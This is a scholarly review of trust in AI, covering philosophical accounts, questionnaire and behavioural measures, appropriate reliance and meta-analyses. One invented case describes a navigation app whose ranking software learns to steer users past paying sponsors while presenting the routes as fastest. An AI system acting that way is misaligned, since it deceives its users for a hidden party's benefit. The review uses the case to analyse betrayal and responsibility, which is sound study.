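Ryan accepts that people trust the companies that build and run AI. His example is eBay, where users rely on the website and its recommendation algorithms but trust the company to deal with fraudsters. In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) call this combination of relying on the technology and trusting its supplier the "duality of trust".

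Trust in a supplier can also affect how people see the product. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that people who face discrimination may have more reason to trust an AI tool if the team that built it represents them. They class this as trust between people "by proxy" and leave it out of their model of trust in AI.

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, consider the general public, who often encounter AI without knowing it, cannot inspect it and seldom choose it. In their view, the public can trust the whole arrangement of rules that AI companies must follow and bodies that enforce them. They warn against confusing this with trust in the companies themselves.

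Knowles and Richards draw on the sociologist Anthony Giddens and on later work about how trust in institutions grows. Patients see a white coat in a hospital and assume that someone has checked the doctor's exam results, so they do not do it themselves. The public could similarly rely on expert auditors, provided that people can see the rules being enforced, for example when a regulator has a harmful system withdrawn. Knowles and Richards suggest that explaining to the public how an algorithm works could reduce trust, because it would imply that ordinary people need to check it themselves. They do not test this prediction.

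Knowles and Richards's account of trust fits a benefits claimant better than a radiologist. A radiologist choosing between two approved diagnostic aids still has to decide how far to depend on each, and she can't work that out from her confidence in the regulator. Knowles and Richards themselves distinguish public trust from the trust that experts may have in individual systems.

### A navigation system that favours sponsored routes

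In an invented case, a driver asks her navigation app for the fastest route to a job interview. A petrol station chain pays the app's company to send cars past its forecourts, and the company doesn't tell users. The driver's route takes four minutes longer than the fastest one, and she arrives late. A second driver, using a different app, also loses four minutes, because a traffic sensor has failed.

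The first driver has a complaint that the second does not, which fits the distinction between betrayal and disappointment well. An account of trust as mere prediction misses this difference, because both drivers made a prediction that turned out wrong.

It is harder to say who betrayed her. The app ranked routes by a score, and the sponsor's payment raised some of the scores. The app had no ill will toward her and no view of her interests. Ryan would attribute the betrayal to the company and to the people in it who approved the scheme.

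For Baier, whether the company betrayed the driver depends on what she was counting on. A customer may rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit and also trust him not to want his customers harmed. If the driver counted only on the company's wish to keep her as a user, she relied on it without trusting it, and it disappointed her but did not betray her. Hawley's account gives her a stronger complaint, because the words "fastest route" on the screen look like a commitment, and the company broke it whatever she thought of its motives. A notice about sponsored routes would weaken that complaint, though perhaps not if the company buried it in the terms of service.

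On the contractual account, the app kept its contract to guide her to the right address but broke its contract to show her the fastest way. It cannot keep that second contract whenever a sponsor's payment changes the ranking, so it is untrustworthy in that respect, and the developer is accountable for it.

She might also blame the regulator. If the law requires companies to disclose sponsorship and the regulator ignored earlier complaints, the regulator has let her down too. If no such law exists, it is hard to name a commitment the regulator broke. Knowles and Richards would still see an institutional failure, but failing to make rules does not obviously betray this driver.

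Suppose that nobody at the company planned this. Engineers trained the route-ranking software to increase revenue, and it learned to favour streets with sponsors on them. Ryan would still hold the company responsible for not having adequate procedures. Baier's definition can also cover the case, because it includes a lack of good will as well as ill will, and a company that never checked what its software was doing to drivers was at least indifferent to them.

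On balance, the case supports looking behind the machine for whoever betrayed the driver. It gives weaker support for banning the word "trust" when talking about the app. Once the driver learns of the scheme, she has reason to suspect every route the app shows her. "Unreliable" describes this poorly, since the app does exactly what the company wants. Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025), in *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, argue that distrust may be justified when people have good reason to believe that someone is using a system against their interests, and that better design alone should not remove it. *Making Trust Safe for AI* adds that accounts allowing trust only in agents also limit people's ability to distrust machines. Such an account may therefore rule out the driver's distrust of the app as well as her trust in it.

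### What people say about trusting AI

In ordinary speech, people do talk of trusting AI. Everett and colleagues describe a 2026 preprint by Landes, Claessens and Everett, *Trust in AI is not a conceptual confusion*, in which participants reported that "I trust the AI" makes sense and is natural to say, unlike "I trust the moon" or "I trust the number five". Everett and colleagues take this as evidence that people regard AI as something that can have good intentions. They also cite older research in which people applied social rules to computers and perceived personalities in them.

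AI seems more like an agent than the moon or the number five, but it also performs tasks that people depend on, and either difference could explain the contrast. Comparing AI with ladders or car brakes, which people depend on but don't usually see as agents, would help to separate the two explanations. If "I trust my brakes" sounds as natural as "I trust AI", people may use "trust" for anything they depend on, without attributing intentions to it.

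Such evidence counts against Metzinger and Ryan if they are claiming that "I trust the AI" has no meaning, since people seem to understand the sentence. But people's comfort with the sentence shows little if the claim is that AI lacks something that trust requires. They may believe, wrongly, that the AI means well, in which case the research documents the error that Ryan complains about. They may also be using "trust" in a looser sense. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) deliberately adopts a broader sense than many philosophers would allow, while accepting that talk of trustworthy AI risks making machines seem human.

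Campaigns can also change usage. Ophelia Deroy, a philosopher in Munich, asks whether people will come to believe that AI can be trusted simply because governments, companies and universities keep repeating the phrase "trustworthy AI". Repetition does tend to make statements seem truer. She is more concerned that the phrase encourages people to treat AI as more than a tool.

The dispute is therefore partly about which concept of trust is worth having. Viehoff proposes four tests for a concept of trust: whether it distinguishes trust from reliance, explains behaviour, fits people's emotional responses and makes sense of distrust. A survey could help show whether a concept fits people's emotional responses, but it can't determine how much weight each test deserves.

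### Whom respondents have in mind

Researchers can study trust in AI without settling this dispute, because even false beliefs affect what people do. But the dispute affects what some questionnaire items can show. Knowles and Richards call it "oddly anthropomorphic" to attribute ability, benevolence and integrity to machines. Several questionnaires that Everett and colleagues list do this. One has an item on whether a system "will act in my best interest", another on whether it "has integrity" and a third on whether it "is sincere".

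The driver could understand the item about her best interest in at least three ways. She might take it literally and answer that software has no concern for her. She might take it to be about the company, which took money to delay her, and disagree. Or she might take it to mean that using the app usually works out well for her, and agree. A low score could therefore reflect either her view of what software is or her distrust of the company. These call for different responses, because better routes would not satisfy someone who thinks the company is dishonest.

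An item on benevolence may still help predict how respondents use a chatbot if they see it as well-meaning. But researchers need to know how respondents interpreted the item. They could ask respondents to explain their answers, or ask separately about the app, the company and the regulator. They could test the philosophers' distinction more directly by asking whether respondents would feel betrayed or disappointed after a failure, and by whom.

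Some questionnaires already include items about the people behind a system. One has the item "The developers are trustworthy". Another has a single item on whether respondents feel assured because a reputable institution made the system and it has therefore gone through credible regulation. Someone who trusts the institution but not the regulator has no good way to answer the second item.

Researchers reviewing the literature have tried to keep these targets apart. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, the extended version of a review by Benk and colleagues, excluded studies that measured trust in something other than AI, such as the organisation providing it. But this rule sorts studies by what the researchers set out to measure, so the review can still include responses from people who rated "the AI" while thinking of the company that sells it.

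## How trust and reliance are measured

Researchers measure trust mainly with questionnaires and reliance by recording what people do with a system's advice. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires.

Both methods also measure things other than trust, such as a respondent's opinion of the company behind a system or a user's wish to finish the task quickly.

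### The main questionnaires

The most common questionnaire is the Trust in Automation scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Some papers call it the Trust between People and Automation scale. Respondents rate 12 statements about a system from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). In the wording AI researchers use, seven statements are favourable, including "The AI is dependable", "The AI has integrity" and "I am familiar with the AI". The other five are unfavourable, including "The AI is deceptive" and "I am wary of the AI".

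Jian and colleagues regarded trust and distrust as opposites, so many researchers reverse the scores on the distrust items (a 7 becomes a 1) and average all 12 items. Others calculate separate scores for trust and distrust. Two papers can therefore use the same questionnaire and report results that are not comparable.

Rewording questionnaires adds to the problem. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that in more than half of publications, researchers alter the established questionnaire they use, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". Few researchers then check that the new version still works.

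Hoffman and colleagues compiled the Trust Scale for Explainable AI for studies of systems that explain their outputs. It draws on older questionnaires, including Jian's, and has eight statements that respondents rate from 1 to 5. One is "The outputs of the AI are very predictable". Agreeing with it raises the trust score, although a predictable system can still be unfair, for example if it turns down every applicant from one district. Only one statement, about being wary, is unfavourable, so the scale can't measure distrust separately.

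*A Multidimensional Conception and Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (Malle and Ullman, 2021) presents a measure that scores four grounds for trust separately. Respondents rate how well 16 words or short phrases describe a robot, with four each for reliability (such as "predictable"), capability ("skilled"), ethics ("has integrity") and sincerity ("candid").

Respondents can also answer "does not fit", so a driver who thinks software cannot be sincere does not have to give a low rating that looks like suspicion.

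Averaging ratings of reliability and integrity into one score hides the difference between them. Suppose one benefits claimant rates an algorithm 7 for reliability and 1 for integrity on a 1-to-7 scale, while another rates it 4 for both. Both average 4, but the first thinks the algorithm is very reliable but unjust, and the second has no strong opinion. Jian's scale combines statements about reliability and integrity in this way, even when researchers score trust and distrust separately.

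Other scores combine beliefs with intentions. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a study of health information, participants rated 11 statements adapted from a questionnaire by McKnight and colleagues. The total covers beliefs about AI assistants as well as willingness to rely on them, follow their advice and share information with them. It also includes a statement about whether the respondent would use the hospital or clinic "backing these technologies", which concerns the provider rather than the assistant.

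### A test of two questionnaires

In the experiment mentioned above, Scharowski and colleagues tested how well such questionnaires work for AI. The 2024 version of their paper covers both Jian's scale and the Trust Scale for Explainable AI, while the 2025 version covers only Jian's.

They recruited 1,500 US residents online and kept data from 1,485. Each participant watched two videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The system worked well in one video and failed in the other. The working car drove safely through a city, while the faulty one did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. The working chatbot gave correct answers to simple questions, while the faulty one stated that 50 is bigger than 5,000. After each video, participants filled in both questionnaires and rated their emotions.

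Both scales clearly separated the working systems from the faulty ones. On Jian's seven-point scale, the favourable items averaged 4.5 for the working chatbot and 1.8 for the faulty one, a difference of about two standard deviations. The unfavourable items averaged 2.1 for the working chatbot and 4.6 for the faulty one. On the five-point explainable-AI scale, the averages were 3.6 and 1.7. But the failures were so blatant that almost any rating of quality would have shown a difference, which makes these results weak evidence that the scales measure trust in particular.

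The researchers also used factor analysis, which tests whether the answers to a set of items better fit a model with one underlying attitude or several. They compared the correlations that each model implies with those in the data. Two common measures of fit are the CFI, which should be at least 0.95, and the RMSEA, a measure of error that should be below 0.06.

| Questionnaire | Model | CFI | RMSEA |
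|---|---|---|---|
| Jian, 12 items | One factor | 0.887 | 0.157 |
| Jian, 10 items (2024 version) | Trust and distrust | 0.961 | 0.110 |
| Jian, 12 items (2025 version) | Trust and distrust | 0.952 | 0.103 |
| Explainable AI, 8 items | One factor | 0.986 | 0.073 |

The explainable-AI scale did well. Its error was slightly above the strict limit, but a single factor fitted adequately both overall and for each of the four videos. Jian's scale failed as a measure of one attitude and did better as a measure of two, though its error stayed high. In the analyses of individual videos, the ten-item version fitted well only for the faulty chatbot.

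The ten-item version leaves out the familiarity item, which was only weakly related to the others, and the wariness item, which was related about equally to both factors, trust and distrust. By 2025 Scharowski and colleagues had gone back to all 12 items, but they still advise researchers to score trust and distrust separately and never average the two.

Trust and distrust formed separate factors but were still strongly correlated, at −0.67, compared with the roughly −0.95 that had led Jian and colleagues to treat them as opposites. Emotions also related differently to each. Positive feelings had a correlation of 0.40 with trust but only −0.14 with distrust, although one would expect correlations of similar size if distrust were simply the opposite of trust. The earlier caveat about negatively worded items still applies, however.

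In both questionnaires, answers to the trust items strongly tended to rise and fall together. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, was about 0.95. The two trust scores had a correlation of 0.93, so the questionnaires measure nearly the same thing. What they measure may not be trust, as the 2024 version points out about Jian's scale. It may be perceived trustworthiness, for example.

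The experiment also doesn't show that combining reliability and integrity into one score is harmless. The two items belonged to the same factor, but participants saw only systems that did well in every way or badly in every way. None of the videos showed a reliable system with a bad purpose, like the navigation app that favours sponsored routes. The two ratings might differ for such an app.

Participants also watched videos of other people's encounters with AI instead of having their own. They rated the risk in the working chatbot's video at 8 on a scale from 0 to 100. If trust requires uncertainty and possible harm, as Lee and See hold, participants had hardly anything to trust the chatbot with in that video.

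### A questionnaire for health advice

In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) argue that general questionnaires are poorly suited to health advice. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash usually knows nothing about its developer or algorithm, and may be unable to say whether the chatbot "behaves in an underhanded manner", a phrase from one of Jian's items. They also agree with Schlicker and colleagues that most existing scales measure perceived trustworthiness rather than trust.

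One account defines trust as willingness to follow an AI's health advice because one expects it to help, and distrust as a protective stance of avoiding the advice because one expects harm. Each has a cognitive part, such as expecting help or harm, and an affective part, such as feeling reassured or uneasy.

The team gave these definitions to the language model GPT-4.1, which wrote candidate items. They used software to remove items that were too similar or did not group consistently. Ten experts rated the remaining 28 for relevance, which cut the number to 10, and 30 laypeople judged whether the items were clear.

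For the main test, 385 adults in the UK each read one of 27 descriptions of a patient's symptoms. They chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and looking after the problem at home. They then read AI-generated advice on the case, chose again and filled in the questionnaire.

A model with separate trust and distrust factors fitted the data very well (CFI = 0.98), and both subscales were internally consistent (alpha = 0.94 for trust and 0.93 for distrust). Scores on a four-item short form correlated very closely with scores on the full scale (*r* = 0.96), so the short form is a practical replacement for the single home-made question that many studies use.

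Kopka and colleagues also report that their scale is more strongly associated with reliance than general trust scales are. Some of this advantage comes from how the scale defines trust, since a scale built on willingness to follow a piece of advice should predict reliance better than one about a system's qualities. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after making their final choice, so some who had followed the advice may have rated it more highly to justify themselves. In that case, reliance influenced stated trust as well as the other way around.

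The design measures how people respond to one answer from a chatbot, but not whether they trust health chatbots in general or how their trust changes over months of use. The symptoms also belonged to an imaginary patient, so a wrong choice could not harm the participants.

### Behavioural measures

People's reports of how much they rely on a system only roughly match what they do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for instance, self-reported reliance had a correlation of 0.43 with following the AI's advice. Researchers therefore also observe behaviour, in five main ways.

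The simplest measure is agreement, the share of decisions in which a person's final answer matches the system's. Agreement can be high even when the person doesn't trust the system. Suppose a doctor and a diagnostic aid each classify 90% of scans correctly as healthy or diseased, and their errors are unrelated. Both will be right on 81% of scans and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% even if the doctor never looks at the aid's output.

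To find out whether a system's advice made a difference, researchers ask people for an answer before showing them the advice. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 asked for this first answer. The switching rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the system's answer.

Switching to the aid's answer can still reflect low self-confidence rather than trust, since people who only guessed at first may accept any advice. Asking participants how sure they are before they see the advice helps to separate the two. Giving a first answer may also make people more attached to their own judgement than they would be at work, where a radiologist might see the aid's mark and the scan at the same time.

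Delegation means handing over a whole task. In one experiment, participants chose how many road images to leave to software that detects potholes. Researchers sometimes calculate the ideal number to delegate from the system's reliability and subtract it from the number the participant chose. If the ideal number is 12 of 20 images and a participant delegates 15, the score is +3, which these researchers interpret as too much trust. But she might think the software is worse than she is and still delegate the extra three because looking at road images is dull. Measuring how long the task takes, or how tiring people find it, would help test this explanation.

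For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If someone first estimates 40, receives advice of 60 and settles on 50, the weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice and above 1 if she overshoots it.

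The formula doesn't work when the advice equals the first estimate, because it would require dividing by zero. Researchers have to drop these cases, although advice that confirms someone's own estimate may affect their trust too. Group averages can also be ambiguous, since an average of 0.5 may mean that everyone moved halfway, or that half the group ignored the advice and half adopted it.

The best weight depends on how accurate both estimates are. If neither is biased and their errors are unrelated, the weight that minimises the average squared error is:

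best weight = (typical error of first estimate)² / [(typical error of first estimate)² + (typical error of advice)²]

"Typical error" means the standard deviation of the errors. If it is 10 for both the person's estimate and the advice, the best weight is 0.5, so a person who moves halfway toward the advice may simply think it is as good as her own estimate. If her typical error is 20 and the advice's is still 10, the best weight is 400/500, or 0.8. If hers is 30, it is 0.9. Two people with the same opinion of an algorithm should therefore give its advice different weights if one is worse at the task, so a high weight may reflect a low opinion of oneself or a high opinion of the algorithm.

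Experimenters can reduce this problem by giving all participants the same advice and telling only a randomly chosen group that it comes from an algorithm. A difference between the groups in the average weight they give the advice should then reflect the label rather than self-confidence.

The last measure is the amount that the first player sends in the trust game. In the version by Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), that player starts with $10, and the experimenter triples whatever she sends. If she sends $6, the second player receives $18. The first player then ends up with $13 if the second returns $9, but only $4 if the second returns nothing.

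In a trust game, the amount the first player sends depends on her generosity and willingness to gamble as well as her trust in the second player. A generous person may send $6 without expecting anything back, while a cautious one may send only $1 to someone she considers honest. Replacing the second player with an AI makes the amount even harder to interpret, because the first player may wonder who, if anyone, keeps the money.

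Low stakes make trust hard to study in these experiments. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found that about 78% of the user studies in its collection included some element of risk, but usually the only risk was losing points or part of a bonus. Only one study used an inherently dangerous task, taking apart electric vehicle batteries. A third of the studies measured trust only once, so they could not detect changes in it.

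### Calibrated trust and appropriate reliance

A high score on any of these measures is good only if trust is calibrated, meaning it matches the system's reliability. About 40% of the 65 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed studied calibration by comparing the trust people reported with what the system could do. In one experiment, participants used systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable and then reported their trust.

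Such a comparison can show whether trust rises with reliability, but not whether it is at the right level, because nobody knows which rating on a seven-point scale corresponds to 80% reliability. If people rate a nearly perfect system 2 out of 7 and a perfect one 3, their trust rises with reliability but is still too low. Researchers could instead ask people to estimate the percentage of cases the system gets right and compare that estimate with the actual percentage. But this measures a belief about performance, and a person can believe a system is accurate without being willing to depend on it.

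Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Calibrated trust doesn't guarantee appropriate reliance. A user who knows that a system is right in 80% of cases has calibrated trust, but if she can't tell which cases it gets wrong, she may follow every one of its mistakes.

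Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two ratios that measure whether people can tell good advice from bad. Both require a first answer, then the advice, then a final answer. In a task with two options, they work as follows:

- Correct reliance on the system is the share of cases in which the person switches to the system's answer, out of those in which she was wrong at first and the system was right.
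- Correct self-reliance is the share of cases in which she keeps her own answer, out of those in which she was right at first and the system was wrong.

Suppose a person and a system disagree on 100 cases, each with two possible answers, so exactly one of them is right in each case. The system is right 60 times and the person 40 times.

She switches in 45 of the 60 cases where the system is right, so her correct reliance on the system is 45/60, or 0.75. She also switches in 24 of the 40 cases where it is wrong and keeps her answer in the other 16, so her correct self-reliance is 16/40, or 0.40. In total, 61 of her final answers (45 + 16) are right, compared with 60 if she had always followed the system.

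Her switching rate is 69%, because she switched in 45 + 24 of the 100 cases. This rate alone is a poor measure of her judgement, because other people could switch just as often with very different results.

| Person who switches 69 times | Switches when system is right (of 60) | Switches when system is wrong (of 40) | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible choice of cases | 60 | 9 | 91 |
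| The person in the example | 45 | 24 | 61 |
| Random choice of cases, on average | 41.4 | 27.6 | 53.8 |
| Worst possible choice of cases | 29 | 40 | 29 |

The person in the example does better than someone who switches at random, because she switches more often when the system is right (75%) than when it is wrong (60%). But with only 100 cases, chance alone would produce a gap this large roughly one time in ten.

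Whether her two ratios are good enough depends on how often the system is right in their disagreements. Here the system is right in 60% of them and she is right in the other 40%, so her final answer is right in 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.40, or 61%, of these cases. If the system were right in 90% of disagreements, the same ratios would give 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.40, or about 72%, while always following the system would give 90%. With these ratios, her own judgement improves on always following the system only if the system is right in less than about 62% of disagreements.

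Reporting both ratios is best because a change in the system can improve one and worsen the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations showing similar examples increased correct reliance on the AI but reduced correct self-reliance.

An overall score for appropriate reliance can rise even when people get no better at overruling wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the overall score rose by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points when the AI explained its advice, depending on how the AI presented the advice. But participants overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

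### The dispute over what "appropriate" means

Researchers disagree about what appropriate trust is, and Mehrotra and colleagues found several definitions in the 65 papers they reviewed. Some require a user's belief about the system to match its actual performance. Another is the number of tasks in which people used the system's right predictions and rejected its wrong ones, which in practice measures the accuracy of their final decisions. By that definition, an expert who ignores the system and is always right has perfectly appropriate trust in it.

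Mehrotra and colleagues propose that trust is appropriate when a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness matches its actual trustworthiness. They accept that this can happen by luck, as when a shopper trusts a website for its polished look and the website happens to deserve it. Jacovi and colleagues would call such trust unwarranted. If the website became less trustworthy but still looked polished, the shopper would have no reason to stop trusting it.

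Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and found three views of appropriate reliance, which can describe the same events very differently. Ten studies used what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which is based only on whether the advice and the final answer were right. Another ten used the view of Schemmer and colleagues, which is also based on the person's first answer and leaves out cases where the advice could not have changed whether that answer was right. The other two used a view from Cabitza and colleagues, which is based on whether the technology's influence on a person does good or harm.

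| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues | Cabitza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct reliance on AI | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect reliance on AI | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

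In the last row, a doctor misses a tumour, the diagnostic aid misses it too, and she signs the report. Calling this over-reliance seems odd, because she had already missed the tumour herself. But the aid's agreement may have stopped her from looking again, and the ratios of Schemmer and colleagues do not measure that effect because they leave such cases out.

Even researchers who count the same events may divide them by different totals. In the example with 100 disagreements, the person followed wrong advice 24 times. The formula for over-reliance in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides this by all the disagreements, which gives 24%. Dividing by the 40 cases where the system was wrong gives 60%. Someone comparing two papers might think one system caused far more over-reliance when the papers only divided by different totals.

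Another objection is that all these measures rely on hindsight. If a user knows that a system is right 80% of the time but can't tell when it is wrong, her best choice may be to always follow it. Yet when the system errs, a researcher who knows the right answer records over-reliance, even though the user had no reason to overrule it.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman compare people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. They define reliance as the probability of following the AI's recommendation. They then measure separately the loss from following it too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to distinguish between cases.

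In the example with 100 disagreements, suppose the screen showed enough information to identify all the system's mistakes. A rational decision-maker would switch 60 times and get all 100 answers right. Someone who switches 69 times can get at most 91 right, losing 9 by relying on the system too often. The person in the example got 61 right, so she lost another 30 by switching in the wrong cases. Better information about the system's overall accuracy might help her recover the 9, but to recover the 30 she needs to get better at recognising its mistakes.

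Suppose instead that nothing on the screen or in her own knowledge could help her tell the system's good advice from its bad advice. A rational decision-maker would then always follow the system and expect 60 right answers. She got 61, so by that standard she can't be faulted. How we judge her therefore depends on what information was available to her. Researchers may know this in a designed experiment, but they will often struggle to establish it in a hospital or a bank.

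Decision theory also accounts for some mistakes being worse than others. Suppose missing a tumour is 20 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan. A doctor should then order the scan whenever the chance of a tumour is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. If 10% of a diagnostic aid's warnings are correct, the doctor should act on all of them, even though nine out of ten of those decisions would count as over-reliance under a definition that considers only whether the aid was right.

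None of these methods works well where there is no agreed right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that this may be true of personal and moral advice, and Raees and Papangelis make a similar point about much of what generative AI produces. If a chatbot advises someone to leave a job, researchers can record whether he does so, but they can't count his choice in either of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios. They could ask whether the advice fitted his values, or whether he regretted the decision a year later, but these are different standards and the decision might meet only one.

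## Features of the system that raise or lower trust

Researchers usually sort the factors that may cause trust (its antecedents) into features of the system, the person and the situation. Early meta-analyses found that features of the system mattered most, especially how well it performed. Later work has complicated this finding, partly because researchers have studied more factors and looked at outcomes besides stated trust.

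### Meta-analyses of many factors

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) collected 29 reports from 1996 to 2010 on trust in robots. Ten had usable correlations and 11 had usable comparisons between groups. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer, Chen and colleagues, 2016) extended this work to automation of all kinds, using comparisons between groups from 30 studies and correlations from 16. The table gives the average effects on trust.

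| Data | System | Person | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, group comparisons (d) | 0.67 | −0.02 | 0.47 |
| Robots, correlations (r) | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Automation, group comparisons (g, a version of d adjusted for small samples) | 0.53 | 0.49 | Too few results |
| Automation, correlations (r) | 0.41 | 0.16 | Too few results |

A figure such as 0.67 averages the effects of everything about the robot that researchers varied, including its reliability, its size and how close it came to people. It also depends on how much they varied them. Comparing a robot that works 95% of the time with one that works 50% of the time should produce a larger effect than comparing 95% with 90%. The table therefore can't show that the system inherently matters more than the person.

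The −0.02 for personal characteristics is especially weak evidence. It comes from two studies with effects of 0.01 and −0.88, which average −0.02 only if the first gets about 97% of the weight. Schaefer and colleagues found a corresponding effect of 0.49 for automation, so the near-zero result probably reflects how little robot researchers had studied personal characteristics by 2011. Hancock and colleagues suspected as much, and listed training, experience, workload, culture and the type of task among the neglected topics. They also noted that nearly all the studies had asked people about their trust only once, after the interaction.

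*Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms, and found that features of the AI, the person and the situation all predicted trust. According to *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them* (Samson and Zaleskiewicz, 2026), features of the AI had the largest effect, but some factors had contradictory effects and researchers had seldom studied how factors combine.

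In *Trust in AI*, a talk about this analysis, Hancock (2021) called rigorous research on the subject "threadbare" and named context and teamwork between people and AI as perhaps the least studied areas. The analysis left out studies of vulnerable groups, including medical patients, so it can't show what makes patients trust a diagnostic system. Hancock also warned that designers could use the findings to raise trust in malevolent systems.

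A newer meta-analysis by Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, covers 104 articles found up to April 2023. Among features of the AI, the quality of the information it produced correlated most strongly with trust (0.37), followed by human-likeness (0.32), the quality of the interaction (0.31), transparency (0.26) and performance (0.24). Yu corrected these correlations for measurement error, which makes them somewhat larger than the raw ones.

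Two factors outside the AI correlated more strongly with trust than any of these: the user's attitude toward technology (0.65) and whether people important to the user thought the user should use AI (0.57). They aren't necessarily stronger causes, because people who answer questions about technology and trust in the same questionnaire may give similar answers simply because the questions are similar.

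In *From Tools to Agents*, Li, Lai and Wang (2025) pooled 287 results from 136 studies, with more than 119,000 participants, to study acceptance of AI, which combines favourable attitudes toward AI with choosing to use it. Each result compares responses to AI with responses to a human doing the same job, and on average people slightly favoured the human (d = −0.15). They then estimated how much each feature of the AI shifted this comparison, holding constant the other features, the task, the participants and the study design.

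| Feature of the AI | Change in d | Results with this feature (of 287) |
|---|---|---|
| More capable than people at the task | +0.48 | 21 |
| General-purpose rather than specialised | +0.28 | 37 |
| Users can see what data it uses | +0.14 (not significant) | 76 |
| Low error | −0.08 (not significant) | 78 |
| Users can see how it works | −0.26 (not significant) | 7 |
| Acts rather than advises | −0.34 | 153 |
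| Human-like appearance or language | −0.38 | 18 |

Capability appears to matter a good deal, because the effect in the first row is nearly half a standard deviation. But these estimates come from comparing different studies, and researchers did not randomly assign which studies had capable or human-like AI. If the studies with human-like AI also involved unpopular uses of it, the estimate for human-likeness could partly reflect those uses, despite the analysis's controls. Some estimates also depend on very few results. For example, Li and colleagues found that people accepted AI more readily when it cost money, but only eight results involved a cost, and their own checks showed that the estimate depended heavily on a few of these.

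### Performance and errors

The military robot system SWORD arrived in Iraq in 2007 to support combat operations, but soldiers never used it in the field. Hancock and colleagues write that soldiers did not trust it to work safely because technical faults had caused it to move unexpectedly.

Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 experiments in *Trust in automation: Integrating empirical evidence on factors that influence trust*. They used the term "learned trust" for trust that comes from experience with a system, such as the soldiers' experience of the robot's behaviour. They distinguished it from a person's general disposition to trust and from the influence of the situation.

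The simplest account of learned trust is that people keep a rough tally of a system's successes and failures. If a loan officer sees a scoring system make one correct prediction and then one error, its record is 50%. If the error comes after 19 correct predictions, the record is 95%. An early error should therefore do more immediate damage to trust than a later one.

The tally also predicts that the damage will fade, because the first system too will have a record of 95% after 20 predictions if it makes no more errors. An early error can still have a lasting effect if the officer stops using the system, since she then sees none of its later successes. She may also look harder for mistakes in a system that made one early.

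In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013), people reported changes in their trust while operating a robot. Early drops in reliability reduced trust at the time, but a questionnaire at the end of the run did not detect the loss. Most of the studies that Hancock and colleagues pooled could have missed such losses because they also measured trust at the end.

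Early errors may reduce trust for longer among people who can recognise them. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust and the Impact of First Impressions with Intelligent Systems* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) found that early errors reduced experts' trust throughout the session. Novices tended to rely on the system too much because they could not tell when it was wrong.

**Errors on easy tasks**

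People don't treat all errors alike. In *Automation Failures on Tasks Easily Performed by Operators Undermine Trust in Automated Aids*, Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had participants look for targets with the help of an automated aid. For some participants, the aid made mistakes on easy trials, where they could see the answer for themselves, while for others it made mistakes only on difficult trials.

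Participants who had seen the aid make errors on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where they most needed help, so their overall performance was worse. They seem to have reasoned that an aid that misses an obvious target will surely miss a faint one. This reasoning is often sensible when judging a person, but the tasks that are hard for software can differ from those that are hard for people.

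Errors on easy cases are also easier to notice. A radiologist who sees a diagnostic aid mark a clip on a patient's gown as a tumour knows at once that it is wrong, but she may never find out about an error on an ambiguous shadow. Her impression of the aid will therefore give too much weight to its obvious mistakes.

**Recovery**

In Lee and Moray's simulated pasteurisation plant, trust fell when a fault occurred and then recovered gradually. Recovery may be slow because an error moves trust further than a success does. For example, if each error moved trust 30% of the way to zero on a hundred-point scale, and each success moved it 10% of the way to 100, one error would take trust from 80 to 56. It would then take eight successes in a row to bring trust back above 80.

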